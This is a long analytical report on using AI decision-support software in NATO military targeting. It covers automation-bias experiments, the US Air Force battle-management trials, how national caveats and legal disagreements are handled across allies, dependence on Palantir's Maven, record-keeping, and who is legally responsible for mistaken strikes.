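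These results are alarming but easy to overinterpret. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification. Participants could also check the robot's answers only against a fading memory. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and it is reasonable for someone who is unsure and believes that to change their answer. Their mistake was to believe it without evidence, even after the robot had told them it could be wrong. An approver who sees only a label and a score is in a similar position, whereas one who can open the source image has a way to check whether the recommendation is right.

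### Cadets, doctors and officers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets did not follow correct advice in 44% of trials, compared with 45% for the public.

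Both pairs of figures are shares of all the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the estimated error rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and skill.

The 44% figure is more doubtful. The experiment was designed so that about 260 of the cadets' 516 rounds would contain correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If every rejection were a cadet keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those 260 rounds. But they were right 77% of the time in practice rounds without a time limit. The count therefore probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrusted good advice.

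The researchers also varied how they described the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was described as a human or an algorithm made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description of the testing was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. In a headquarters, responding to such a description makes sense only if the tests covered the task at hand.

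Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the comparison cannot establish that. West Point selects its students, the cadets knew more about AI from the start, and the two groups took part three years apart. The cadets' result is also based on only 20 errors. No one in the experiment faced the stress of war, yet *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites research in which automation bias grows under pressure.

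Evidence from medicine suggests that long experience does not remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product would probably make fewer errors than this simulated one, but rarer errors might be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

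Most evidence about serving officers concerns their opinions. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that American service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a near-equal. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) presents an October 2023 experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges judged hypothetical AI systems with varying features. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, which suggests that senior officers do not simply trust or distrust AI as such. But an officer who expresses careful views in a survey may still approve a recommendation without reading it late in a busy night shift. No published experiment appears to measure how often serving officers approve wrong targets.

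### The US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tested software with serving personnel on tasks much closer to their daily work. It held three trials in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams worked in sprints to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

ExecutiveGov reports that crews in the first trial worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. According to the Air Force, they planned seven times faster with the software and made no more mistakes than without it. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the crews used the software second.

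The second trial, in July, dealt with choosing the best weapon for a target that staff had already identified. The software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading all of them in an hour would have less than 0.3 seconds for each, so in practice software would also have to choose which ones people see.

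In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software wrote ten in eight seconds, but some of its plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Noticing such errors takes expertise and time, and a faster process leaves less time to check each plan.

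The third trial, in September, produced the most impressive figures. The best software wrote plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that American, British and Canadian operators working without the software took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. On these figures, requiring operators to plan unaided would have led to more bad plans.

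The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, however. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), it set the best of several tools against typical human performance, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover. The simulation did not fully include weather, which caused the subtle errors that Claude described. A viable plan may also be unlawful, and the figures do not show whether staff identified the target correctly.

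The Air Force does not appear to have published how often battle managers caught the plans that did not work, which would be the most useful result for an approver. It has reported that their trust in the software grew. One lieutenant who began as a sceptic called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her confidence in it. Such confidence is reasonable if users finish the remaining 20% themselves, but risky if it leads them to stop checking for what is missing.

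A follow-on trial in May 2026 linked tools from different companies, so that one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes an air battle manager who said that one task used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. The team had apparently used the time saved to do more tasks, with roughly ten minutes for each. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, in the latest trial, an Air Force scientist said a well-designed team of people and machines could free up operators' mental capacity. Whether that improves judgement depends on whether commanders let operators use that capacity to check the tools' recommendations.

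### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's training and staffing can make operators more likely to over-rely on a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, and both have a mode in which they can fire without further human action.

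Army guidance from 2002 made automatic operation the default for the Patriot missile defence system, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, the system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft that it had misidentified. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but this did not prevent the error. A later official review also blamed Patriot's displays, software and procedures, so better training alone might not have been enough.

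The Navy put more weight on human decisions. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

Yet the worst accident involved Aegis. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting good advice, while CSET says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

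Two systems and a few accidents are not enough evidence to establish which approach is safer. Patriot crews also face different threats than a ship's crew does, and the manual that CSET cites for the Navy's attitude appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster. The cases do show that relying too much on software and wrongly rejecting its output can both be fatal. Warning crews to distrust the software may therefore prevent errors like the Patriot crews' in 2003 but encourage errors like the Vincennes crew's in 1988.

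There is also a little experimental evidence of such distrust. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with recommendations about cyber threats when the advice came from AI. Those with more security expertise were more likely to agree with recommendations. But disagreement is a mistake only if the advice is good, and cyber analysis is very different from targeting.

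### Remedies for over-reliance

*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, argues that a person whose only task is to approve a machine's proposals will lose concentration and eventually skill. Researchers and armed forces have proposed several ways to prevent this, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Training has the most support, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets' lower error rate is consistent with a benefit, and the Patriot case suggests that drills in quick acceptance do harm. CSET recommends qualification standards for users and possibly requalification when the technology changes, which would suit software that engineers update often. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025) introduces a joint study in which JAPCC and NATO's command and control centre (C2COE) made similar proposals. NATO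 C2COE's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*, a summary of a related workshop, calls for training in realistic conditions, regular outside checks on the AI, and practice that keeps human skills alive. These ideas are sensible, but the two centres did not test them. The radiologists' results suggest that training should include software that performs well for a long time and then fails, because a good record makes people less vigilant.

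Forced delay makes people think before they accept an answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance in a healthy meal-planning task. A system could withhold its recommendation until the user has studied the evidence, or show it only on request. But participants in the drone experiment chose an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still deferred to it. A delay probably helps only if people have evidence to examine during it. Even one minute may be too long when a launcher is about to fire. For prepared targets, a delay mainly adds labour, and two extra minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of staff time.

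Telling users how uncertain the software is has had mixed results. Cadets responded to a description of the adviser's testing, while the comparison group from the public barely did. The robot's general warning that it could be wrong did not stop people from deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best got users to verify the output independently. An analyst could verify a statement such as "the roof is under snow, and this model often fails on snow", but not a score of 0.7. People can use only a limited number of warnings. Before an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to see that the aircraft was stalling.

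A second person's check can help if that person works independently. Suppose each of two analysts misses one wrong recommendation in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in 25. If the second analyst follows the first, the pair will still miss one in five. The drone experiment suggests that agreement could then do harm, because it makes people more confident even when it is no evidence that they are right. The second analyst should therefore reach a view before seeing the first one's decision. Having several people on the task did not stop an Aegis crew from shooting down the airliner. None of these experiments tested independent double checks on targeting recommendations, and the method would double the work at a stage that is already short of staff.

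Caps on volume would limit how many recommendations one person may approve in an hour. The main argument for them is that even a well-trained person cannot read a ten-minute file in 86 seconds. Nobody appears to have tested a cap in targeting. If the rule required ten minutes for each newly found target, one person could approve six an hour, or 72 in a 12-hour shift without breaks. A headquarters would need at least three approvers to approve 200 such targets a day, and more if the targets came in bursts.

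Hart would probably object that a fixed cap could lead to a lost battle. A headquarters could partly address this by setting a higher limit for prepared targets, exempting self-defence, and letting a senior commander lift the cap for a stated period and reason. The commander would then openly accept a higher risk of error, instead of leaving a tired approver to bear that risk and perhaps the blame. NATO could also base the cap on evidence from exercises in which planners add known false targets to the queue and raise the pace until approvers begin to miss them.

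## Running one targeting process under several nations' rules

NATO allies share one targeting cycle, but each keeps its own law, its own limits on civilian harm and the right to refuse a strike. A NATO commander can lift a cap on approvals but cannot make a member state's aircraft carry out a strike. AI makes this harder to manage, because a recommendation may combine several countries' data and software before anyone with a national veto sees it.

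### National caveats and approvals

A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on what its forces may do in a NATO operation. NATO treats national targeting guidance as a sovereign right and wants governments to settle it before a crisis. The guidance should cover which targets need the country's approval before its forces attack them, who gives that approval and how.

A national approval authority, posted to SHAPE or the joint task force headquarters, applies these rules with help from legal, policy and targeting advisers. NATO dropped the old name for the job, "red card holder", from its 2021 doctrine but kept the authority's power to veto its country's part in a strike. If a target exceeds the government's limits, the authority must refer it to the capital.

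Suppose the North Atlantic Council permits strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, and the estimate for the warehouse suspected of holding missiles is three. If the Netherlands has set its own limit at two, a Dutch F-35 can attack only after the Dutch government agrees, even though the target is within the task force commander's authority.

NATO calls a target sensitive if action against it needs review at the alliance's strategic level, at national level or both. A government may also review targets that NATO does not consider sensitive, but it should tell NATO well in advance so that planners can allow time. They can do this for a warehouse that staff have studied for a month. If lorries start carrying its missiles away at night, however, a government that needs three hours to answer effectively prevents the strike.

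A country's veto covers only its own participation. The task force commander must take account of national caveats, but may be able to assign the target to another ally's aircraft.

### The reservations to the doctrine

A reservation records that a country does not accept part of a NATO text or will apply it differently. Belgium, Germany and the United States entered reservations to the targeting doctrine in 2021, and NATO warns that the printed list may be incomplete. One of the ten US reservations directs American personnel to use US doctrine where the targeting doctrine is inconsistent with NATO's higher-level doctrine.

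The allies do not fully agree on what a target is. NATO's agreed definition includes any area, object, person or group on which a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create a physical or psychological effect. The United States defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. The people living near the warehouse could be a target under NATO's definition if the alliance wanted to persuade them to leave, but not under the US definition, because they perform no function for the enemy. Germany considers the 2021 edition of NATO's doctrine too narrow. It reads that edition as limiting targets to the adversary and prefers the previous edition's approach, which drew targets from every actor in the commander's plan.

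In a shared database, the word "target" could mark either an audience for leaflets or a building to bomb. Officers can ask one another which they mean, but a model trained on those records might learn to nominate both. The database needs a separate field for the intended action.

Dual-use objects, which serve both military and civilian purposes, cause a more serious disagreement. Suppose the warehouse is on the no-strike list because an aid agency stores food in one half, and software then finds missiles in the other. NATO's rule for the list allows an attack only if the protected function has stopped. For example, a hospital that contains an enemy command post but still treats patients keeps its protected status. As long as the agency distributes food from the warehouse, the rule appears to bar an attack, except in self-defence.

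The United States rejects this rule. It holds that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that military use removes its protected status even if the civilian use continues. It argues that otherwise an enemy could protect a military objective by placing it alongside a protected object. A US commander would still have to weigh the harm to aid workers and the loss of food when judging proportionality. Germany also considers a dual-use facility a military objective by definition, whereas NATO says it may or may not be one.

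The American argument about shielding is serious, but NATO may restrict its forces more than the law does, so the allies could keep the rule as policy without presenting it as a legal requirement. They could also prevent software from hiding their disagreement. A model that must choose between "missile depot" and "food store" discards the fact on which the legal answer depends. If it reported military use and continuing civilian use as separate findings, each country could apply its own rule.

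### One uncertain output, two decisions

Now suppose the warehouse is not on the no-strike list and normally holds flour. A model estimates a 70% chance that it contains missiles, and tests have shown that such estimates are about right. Clouds prevent another look, and the enemy may move any missiles by morning. Dutch and American aircraft are both within range.

The Netherlands is a party to Additional Protocol I, under which an object that normally serves civilians counts as civilian in case of doubt. A 30% chance that the building contains only flour would ordinarily count as doubt, so a Dutch legal adviser would probably recommend refusing the target until more evidence arrived.

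An American commander might decide differently. In its reservation, the United States denied that customary law contains any such presumption. In 2023 the Pentagon moved closer to its allies by revising its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. But a 70% finding is arguably such information. The commander would still have to do everything feasible to verify the target and reach reasonable certainty, and many would refuse to approve the strike at 70%. But an American commander who believed that the missiles would hit a city that night would have more legal room than a Dutch one to approve it.

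If the headquarters then gives the target to the American aircraft, it may break no rule, yet its choice of aircraft has determined which legal standard protects the people in the building. NATO requires records of legal advice, but its doctrine does not clearly oblige the headquarters to tell the American commander about the Dutch objection. It should do so, because a refusal based on doubt, unlike one based only on a national casualty limit, contains information about the building.

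### From a Norwegian image to a Dutch aircraft

Everyone in that example could see the doubt, but it is harder to see when several countries have contributed to the recommendation. Suppose Norway supplies a satellite image and a British model labels a warehouse in the image as a depot. Maven links the label to lorry movements and ranks the target, and the headquarters offers it to a Dutch F-35.

Norway can withhold the image or tag it "not for targeting". It loses some of this control once the British model has turned the image into a label, because the software copies the restriction to the label only if engineers have programmed it to. Under NATO's doctrine, a Norwegian representative should have access to the target lists at the headquarters. But if a list did not record its sources, the representative could not tell from it that a Norwegian image had helped put the warehouse there.

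The headquarters can inspect the British model's label and score, but the training images may be secret. NATO's rules for offensive cyber operations offer a precedent. Members keep control of their tools, and alliance staff may know little about how these work, but members must provide the minimum information needed for a legal review. For a model, that minimum could include what it recognises, the conditions in which British testers tried it, and its error rates. A headquarters that did not receive this information could refuse to run the model.

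Other countries may find the steps inside Maven the hardest part of the targeting process to reconstruct. Palantir provides the software and system models, according to AFCEA, but the ranking of targets might come from a tool that a NATO officer wrote a month earlier. The platform's access controls protect Norway's secrets, but they could also prevent a Dutch lawyer from opening a Norwegian image. To give the lawyer access, the headquarters would have to accept that checking a target counts as a need to know.

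The Netherlands can refuse to fly, which is the strongest power anyone in the chain has over the Dutch strike. But its approval authority sees a target folder that others prepared. The folder may list two sources that both depend on the British model, and a casualty estimate that Dutch analysts cannot recalculate. If the Dutch cannot examine the evidence, they cannot judge for themselves whether to strike this warehouse. They can only refuse every target of this kind or trust the earlier checks.

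Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, identifies three candidates for command responsibility in a shared strike: the state whose platform carried it out, the state whose sensors and data cued it, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for engagement. None is designated in advance. In this example they would be the Netherlands, Norway and the NATO commander. The list omits the United Kingdom and Palantir, although the error may have come from their software. (Whether a state is legally responsible for assisting another's strike is a separate matter.)

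### Oktenli's machine-readable thresholds

Oktenli's proposal concerns autonomous systems that act faster than people can review them. Each state would declare its threshold for permitting a lethal action in machine-readable form. A shared system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and log which one it used, and the allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. The aim is to keep a cautious ally from discovering afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules would have forbidden.

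The same method could work for decision support. The Netherlands might declare that its aircraft will attack only if the estimated civilian death toll is no more than two and the latest image is less than an hour old. Planners would then stop offering Dutch crews targets that their government had already ruled out, and could refer borderline ones to The Hague earlier. An investigator could also see which national rules the software had applied and when. These changes would help particularly with dynamic targets.

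Oktenli's default, that the strictest threshold governs the whole operation, is harder to justify. One country's limit of zero expected deaths would also stop American aircraft from attacking a depot with one expected death. Today a caveat restricts only the country that declares it. Oktenli's rule would give the most cautious ally a veto over everyone else's strikes, possibly when enemy missiles were about to kill many more people.

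NATO could apply only the rules of the countries taking part in a strike, but it would have to decide which countries count as taking part. If only the Netherlands counts, because its aircraft drops the bomb, Norway may discover that its image contributed to a strike it would have refused. If every country that supplied data counts, a recommendation based on data from ten countries would be subject to ten sets of rules. Governments might respond by withholding data or declaring looser limits than they apply. As a compromise, NATO could attach Norway's limits to its image, so that staff would have to justify any target outside those limits without using the image.

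It is also not always clear which nation's rules are the strictest. Suppose the Netherlands allows up to two expected deaths and requires one kind of sensor, while Norway allows up to five but requires two kinds. A target with one expected death and one kind of sensor passes the Dutch rules, and a target with four expected deaths and two kinds of sensor passes the Norwegian rules. A system that combined the Dutch limit on deaths with the Norwegian sensor requirement would reject both targets, so the joint rule would be stricter than either country's own.

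Other national rules depend on judgement to different degrees.

| National rule | What a state could declare | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on civilian harm | A maximum number of expected deaths | Whether harm below the limit is excessive for this target |
| Independent evidence | The number and kinds of sensor | Whether the sources really are independent |
| Presumption in case of doubt | A minimum probability | Whether the figure is reliable here and what doubt remains |
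| Dual-use objects | Whether continuing civilian use bars an attack | Whether the civilian use has stopped |
| "Appropriate" human judgement | Who must approve, and perhaps a minimum time | Whether that person understood enough to decide |

The last row is awkward for the United States because an American declaration would have to fix in advance a standard that official US guidance, as Oktenli notes, describes as deliberately flexible. Declaring limits also creates a security problem, since an enemy who obtained the Dutch limit of two could house three civilians beside each launcher.

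Some reasons for refusing a strike concern policy rather than law. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. No fixed rule determines whether a lawful strike should go ahead, and the answer may change within a day.

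Declared thresholds would therefore be useful for stopping a target or referring it to a person, but passing them should never count as approval. The exercises are probably the best part of Oktenli's proposal, and NATO could hold them before building any of the software. Staff could present the 70% warehouse to several national authorities and record their answers, reasons and how long each took. Summers wants allied governments to agree on which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate these systems, and such an exercise would show where they disagree.

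### Dependence on one American supplier

A log of national thresholds would be of little use to an ally that could not read it. To find out why its F-35 was given the warehouse as a target, the Netherlands might need the source images, the model's version and settings, and a record of what each user saw. NATO may hold some of these records, while others may belong to Palantir or another company. Summers notes that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war with Iran, so even Palantir may be unable to explain what a model on its platform did. NATO does not appear to have published the terms on which a member state can obtain these records or keep them after a contract ends.

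NATO relied on the United States for targeting long before it bought Maven from Palantir. Its method of estimating civilian harm is American, and its shared database of potential targets and protected sites is derived mainly from an American one. Both would remain in place if NATO replaced Palantir.

Public debate has focused on whether someone in America could turn off Maven, NATO's AI system. In October 2026, Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink satellites. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the use of interceptor drones. Elon Musk said that the American military decides the limits, while President Trump said that he was not responsible. When this raised worries about Maven, Palantir's Louis Mosley said that neither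 the company nor the American government can switch it off (Fox and Lion, *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink*, 2026).

If Mosley is right that the system cannot be switched off from outside, a headquarters could keep working through a political dispute. But it may still depend on the supplier for updates and repairs, and the assurance does not cover access to logs. Without those logs, a NATO investigator might be unable to find out why a working platform ranked a flour warehouse so highly.

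The supplier's government may also change its policy. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that Europeans assumed American systems would keep following the principles the allies had agreed on, but that Washington now prioritizes speed and has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European buyers would be safer if they wrote the safeguards they need into their contracts.

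In the Netherlands, the dispute is now about what parliament knows, since it cannot hold a minister to account for software it does not know is in use. In June 2026 AFCEA mentioned a call by the Dutch House of Representatives for a European alternative within two years. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has since set a target of mid-2028 for a sovereign system, but no date for ending its relationship with Palantir. On 27 October the member of parliament Laurens Dassen, citing an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money, asked in written questions whether the ministry had long been running a pilot to explore buying Maven and, if so, why it had not told the House when members asked. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026) relayed a summer report that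 described the Netherlands as still evaluating the system.

France has gone further with its own platform, Arcadia, which it began testing at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026) names Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus among the companies behind it. The French Army has also developed its own language model for staff officers, Berthier, according to Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026). The head of the French armed forces, quoted in Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026), argues that control of data is central to sovereignty and that France cannot leave it to China or the United States.

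Arcadia may not be fully ready by France's target of mid-2027. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, reported in October that it would not enter service before the end of 2027, though the two dates may refer to different stages.

A French platform would probably make it easier for French investigators to get records from the supplier, but a Dutch officer would still be using a foreign system. If Norway, France and the Netherlands each used a different platform, a recommendation would also pass through more software, and its history could be lost when one system exported a label without the evidence behind it. A new platform might also run the same model as the old one, since Mistral AI also supplies models that can run on Maven.

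NATO officials defend Maven mainly by pointing to what it can do. The alliance's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find anything else that could combine such diverse data and make sense of it as flexibly, according to a November Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post as *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Colonel Arnel David of Task Force Maven said a misinformation campaign had misled the public about NATO's work with the system. He also pointed to French, German, Finnish and British companies whose tools now work on the platform. That point is more relevant here, because an ally may be able to replace a model it distrusts without replacing Maven. As reported, neither man explained what a country can inspect before its aircraft attack.

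Capability matters for accountability because a weaker system may make more mistakes. A person familiar with Germany's plans told Reuters the options on its shortlist could provide about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. The loss might be tolerable if the missing 20% were convenient planning tools, but losing the ability to trace a target to its sources would be much worse. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said Europe's expertise is plentiful but too fragmented.

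The argument continued in December, when Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, according to Oren (2026), in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. Whichever supplier a government chooses, it could require that its approval authority can access the source images, model version and full log for any target offered to its forces, and keep a copy when the contract ends. Germany and the Netherlands have not yet chosen their new systems, so they can still make this a condition of purchase.

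## Investigating a strike and establishing who answers for it

A right to the full log of a target is of little use if the log omits what an investigator will need. Suppose a Dutch F-35 destroys the warehouse that software had flagged as a missile depot, and rescuers find flour and the bodies of four night workers. An investigator deciding whether anyone did wrong has to establish what each person knew before the bomb fell, much of which came from a screen.

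### Recording what the software showed

NATO already considers it imperative to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them. The stated aim is to ensure that its documents comply with the rules of engagement, the law and alliance policy. A staff could probably meet that aim with the minutes of the validation board and a signed approval. These papers would show that the board accepted the warehouse as a depot, but not that the model scored it 0.7 on Monday, up from 0.4 before an update the previous week.

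| What to record | What it could establish about the warehouse | Closest existing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and known weaknesses | Whether the headquarters used the model that reviewers had approved | British rules require information on known errors; the American directive requires auditable technology and data sources, but only for weapons |
| Source data and their dates | Whether the image was current, and whether two sources were really one | NATO's traceability principle, which does not specify any record |
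| The output as the user saw it, with any warnings | What the approver could have known | Britain's targeting programme asks companies for audit trails that nobody can alter |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether anyone looked at the evidence | None in NATO's published rules |
| Reasons for accepting the recommendation | Whether the approver judged the target or only confirmed it | NATO's duty to record decisions, on a generous reading |

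No published NATO rule appears to require the whole set. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An American-led political declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by September 2024, calls for documentation that a country's own defence staff can audit. West (2024) points out in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that the declaration is not binding. For now, any requirement for a full record would have to come from a contract, a national rule or the targeting annex.

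The Cove offers the most concrete proposal. After each strike that began with an AI recommendation, the unit would record the model, its confidence score, the evidence staff used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. Staff would flag a recommendation for later review, without stopping the strike, if a partner had supplied it or if engineers had recently updated the model. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The proposal is meant to provoke discussion among Australian units and is not doctrine anywhere.

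Software could produce most of this record automatically, so the extra work would mainly be writing down reasons. The software would have to save the screen as the user saw it. An investigator who reran the model six months later might get a different result, because the data, the settings and perhaps the model would have changed.

Detailed logs also carry a risk for the officers who approve strikes. If the system records every click an officer makes but not who chose the training images, the officer will be the easiest person to blame. The record therefore has to include earlier choices as well.

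### What each kind of responsibility requires

Military discipline has the lowest threshold. The authorities have to show that an officer broke an order or neglected a duty, and under American military law, negligence can be enough. But a vague duty to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is much harder to enforce than a rule requiring a second source. Each country disciplines its own troops, so the chain of command that set the pace of the operation may judge the people who could not keep up.

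A conviction for a war crime usually requires proof of what the accused believed. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The officer who approved the strike on the flour warehouse thought it held missiles. An honest mistake of fact rules out liability under the statute if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if a more careful officer would not have made it. Some other courts have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. In those courts, a log could be important evidence that the officer knew of the risk if it shows that the officer dismissed an on-screen warning that the image was five months old.

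Under command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. West argues that this doctrine and the law of state responsibility are together enough to keep people accountable when armed forces use AI. But command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software is not a subordinate, and an analyst who carelessly accepts a false label has usually committed no war crime. The doctrine would apply if analysts knowingly approved labels that identified civilians as fighters and their commander let it continue.

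West also draws a stricter duty from the rule on precautions. Under this duty, a commander who relies on an AI system that is worse than the available staff at identifying targets or estimating harm breaks the law, even if no civilian dies. This reading is sensible, and it gives the results of pre-deployment tests a direct legal use. A criminal trial would still require proof of intent or knowledge.

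State responsibility mostly does not depend on what one officer believed. The acts of a country's armed forces count as acts of the state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. West extends this to designing, programming and maintaining an autonomous weapon as well as using it. A state that has broken the law must stop, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation. But destroying a flour warehouse by mistake is not automatically a breach, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target but are not required to be right. The victims' lawyers would have to identify something feasible that the force failed to do, such as looking at a newer photograph.

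A state that assists another's unlawful strike is responsible for its assistance only if it knows the circumstances of the unlawful act and the act would also have been unlawful if the assisting state had committed it. These conditions come from the standard articles on state responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission. If Norway supplied the image of the warehouse and honestly believed the building was a depot, it would lack that knowledge. Its position would be weaker if it kept sending images after learning that the headquarters' model regularly misclassified flour stores as depots.

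NATO has its own legal personality and could in principle be responsible alongside its members. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations, the conduct of troops lent to an organisation is attributed to that organisation if it has effective control over the conduct. A NATO headquarters selected the warehouse and a Dutch authority could have vetoed the strike, so lawyers could argue that either or both had control.

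Few such arguments would reach a judge. The 1951 Ottawa Agreement gives NATO immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and in 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld SHAPE's immunity in a dispute with fuel suppliers. NATO is also not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. When NATO bombed Serbia's state broadcaster in 1999, victims' relatives took the member states to the European Court of Human Rights instead. In 2001 the court ruled that the people in the building had not been within those states' jurisdiction.

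Suppliers have also been hard to sue, at least in the United States. After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, passengers' relatives sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. An appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because American law bars suits over combat activities, and it applied the same reasoning to the companies. A separate rule protects contractors that built equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. It is uncertain how that rule would apply to a platform on which users build their own applications. A government that bought faulty targeting software could more realistically sue for breach of contract, if the contract specified what the software must do.

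### Belgrade, Kunduz, Libya and Hawija

NATO members have made or supported mistaken strikes for decades without AI, and those cases show how the routes to accountability work in practice.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. An officer had used an unsuitable method to work out the location from street addresses, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old site. One intelligence officer raised doubts about the location, but the strike went ahead. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage to the embassy, but China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

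In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against a criminal investigation because the aircrew had received the wrong target and senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. The whole military chain thus avoided prosecution because the bad data came from outside it, long before an AI model could have supplied that data.

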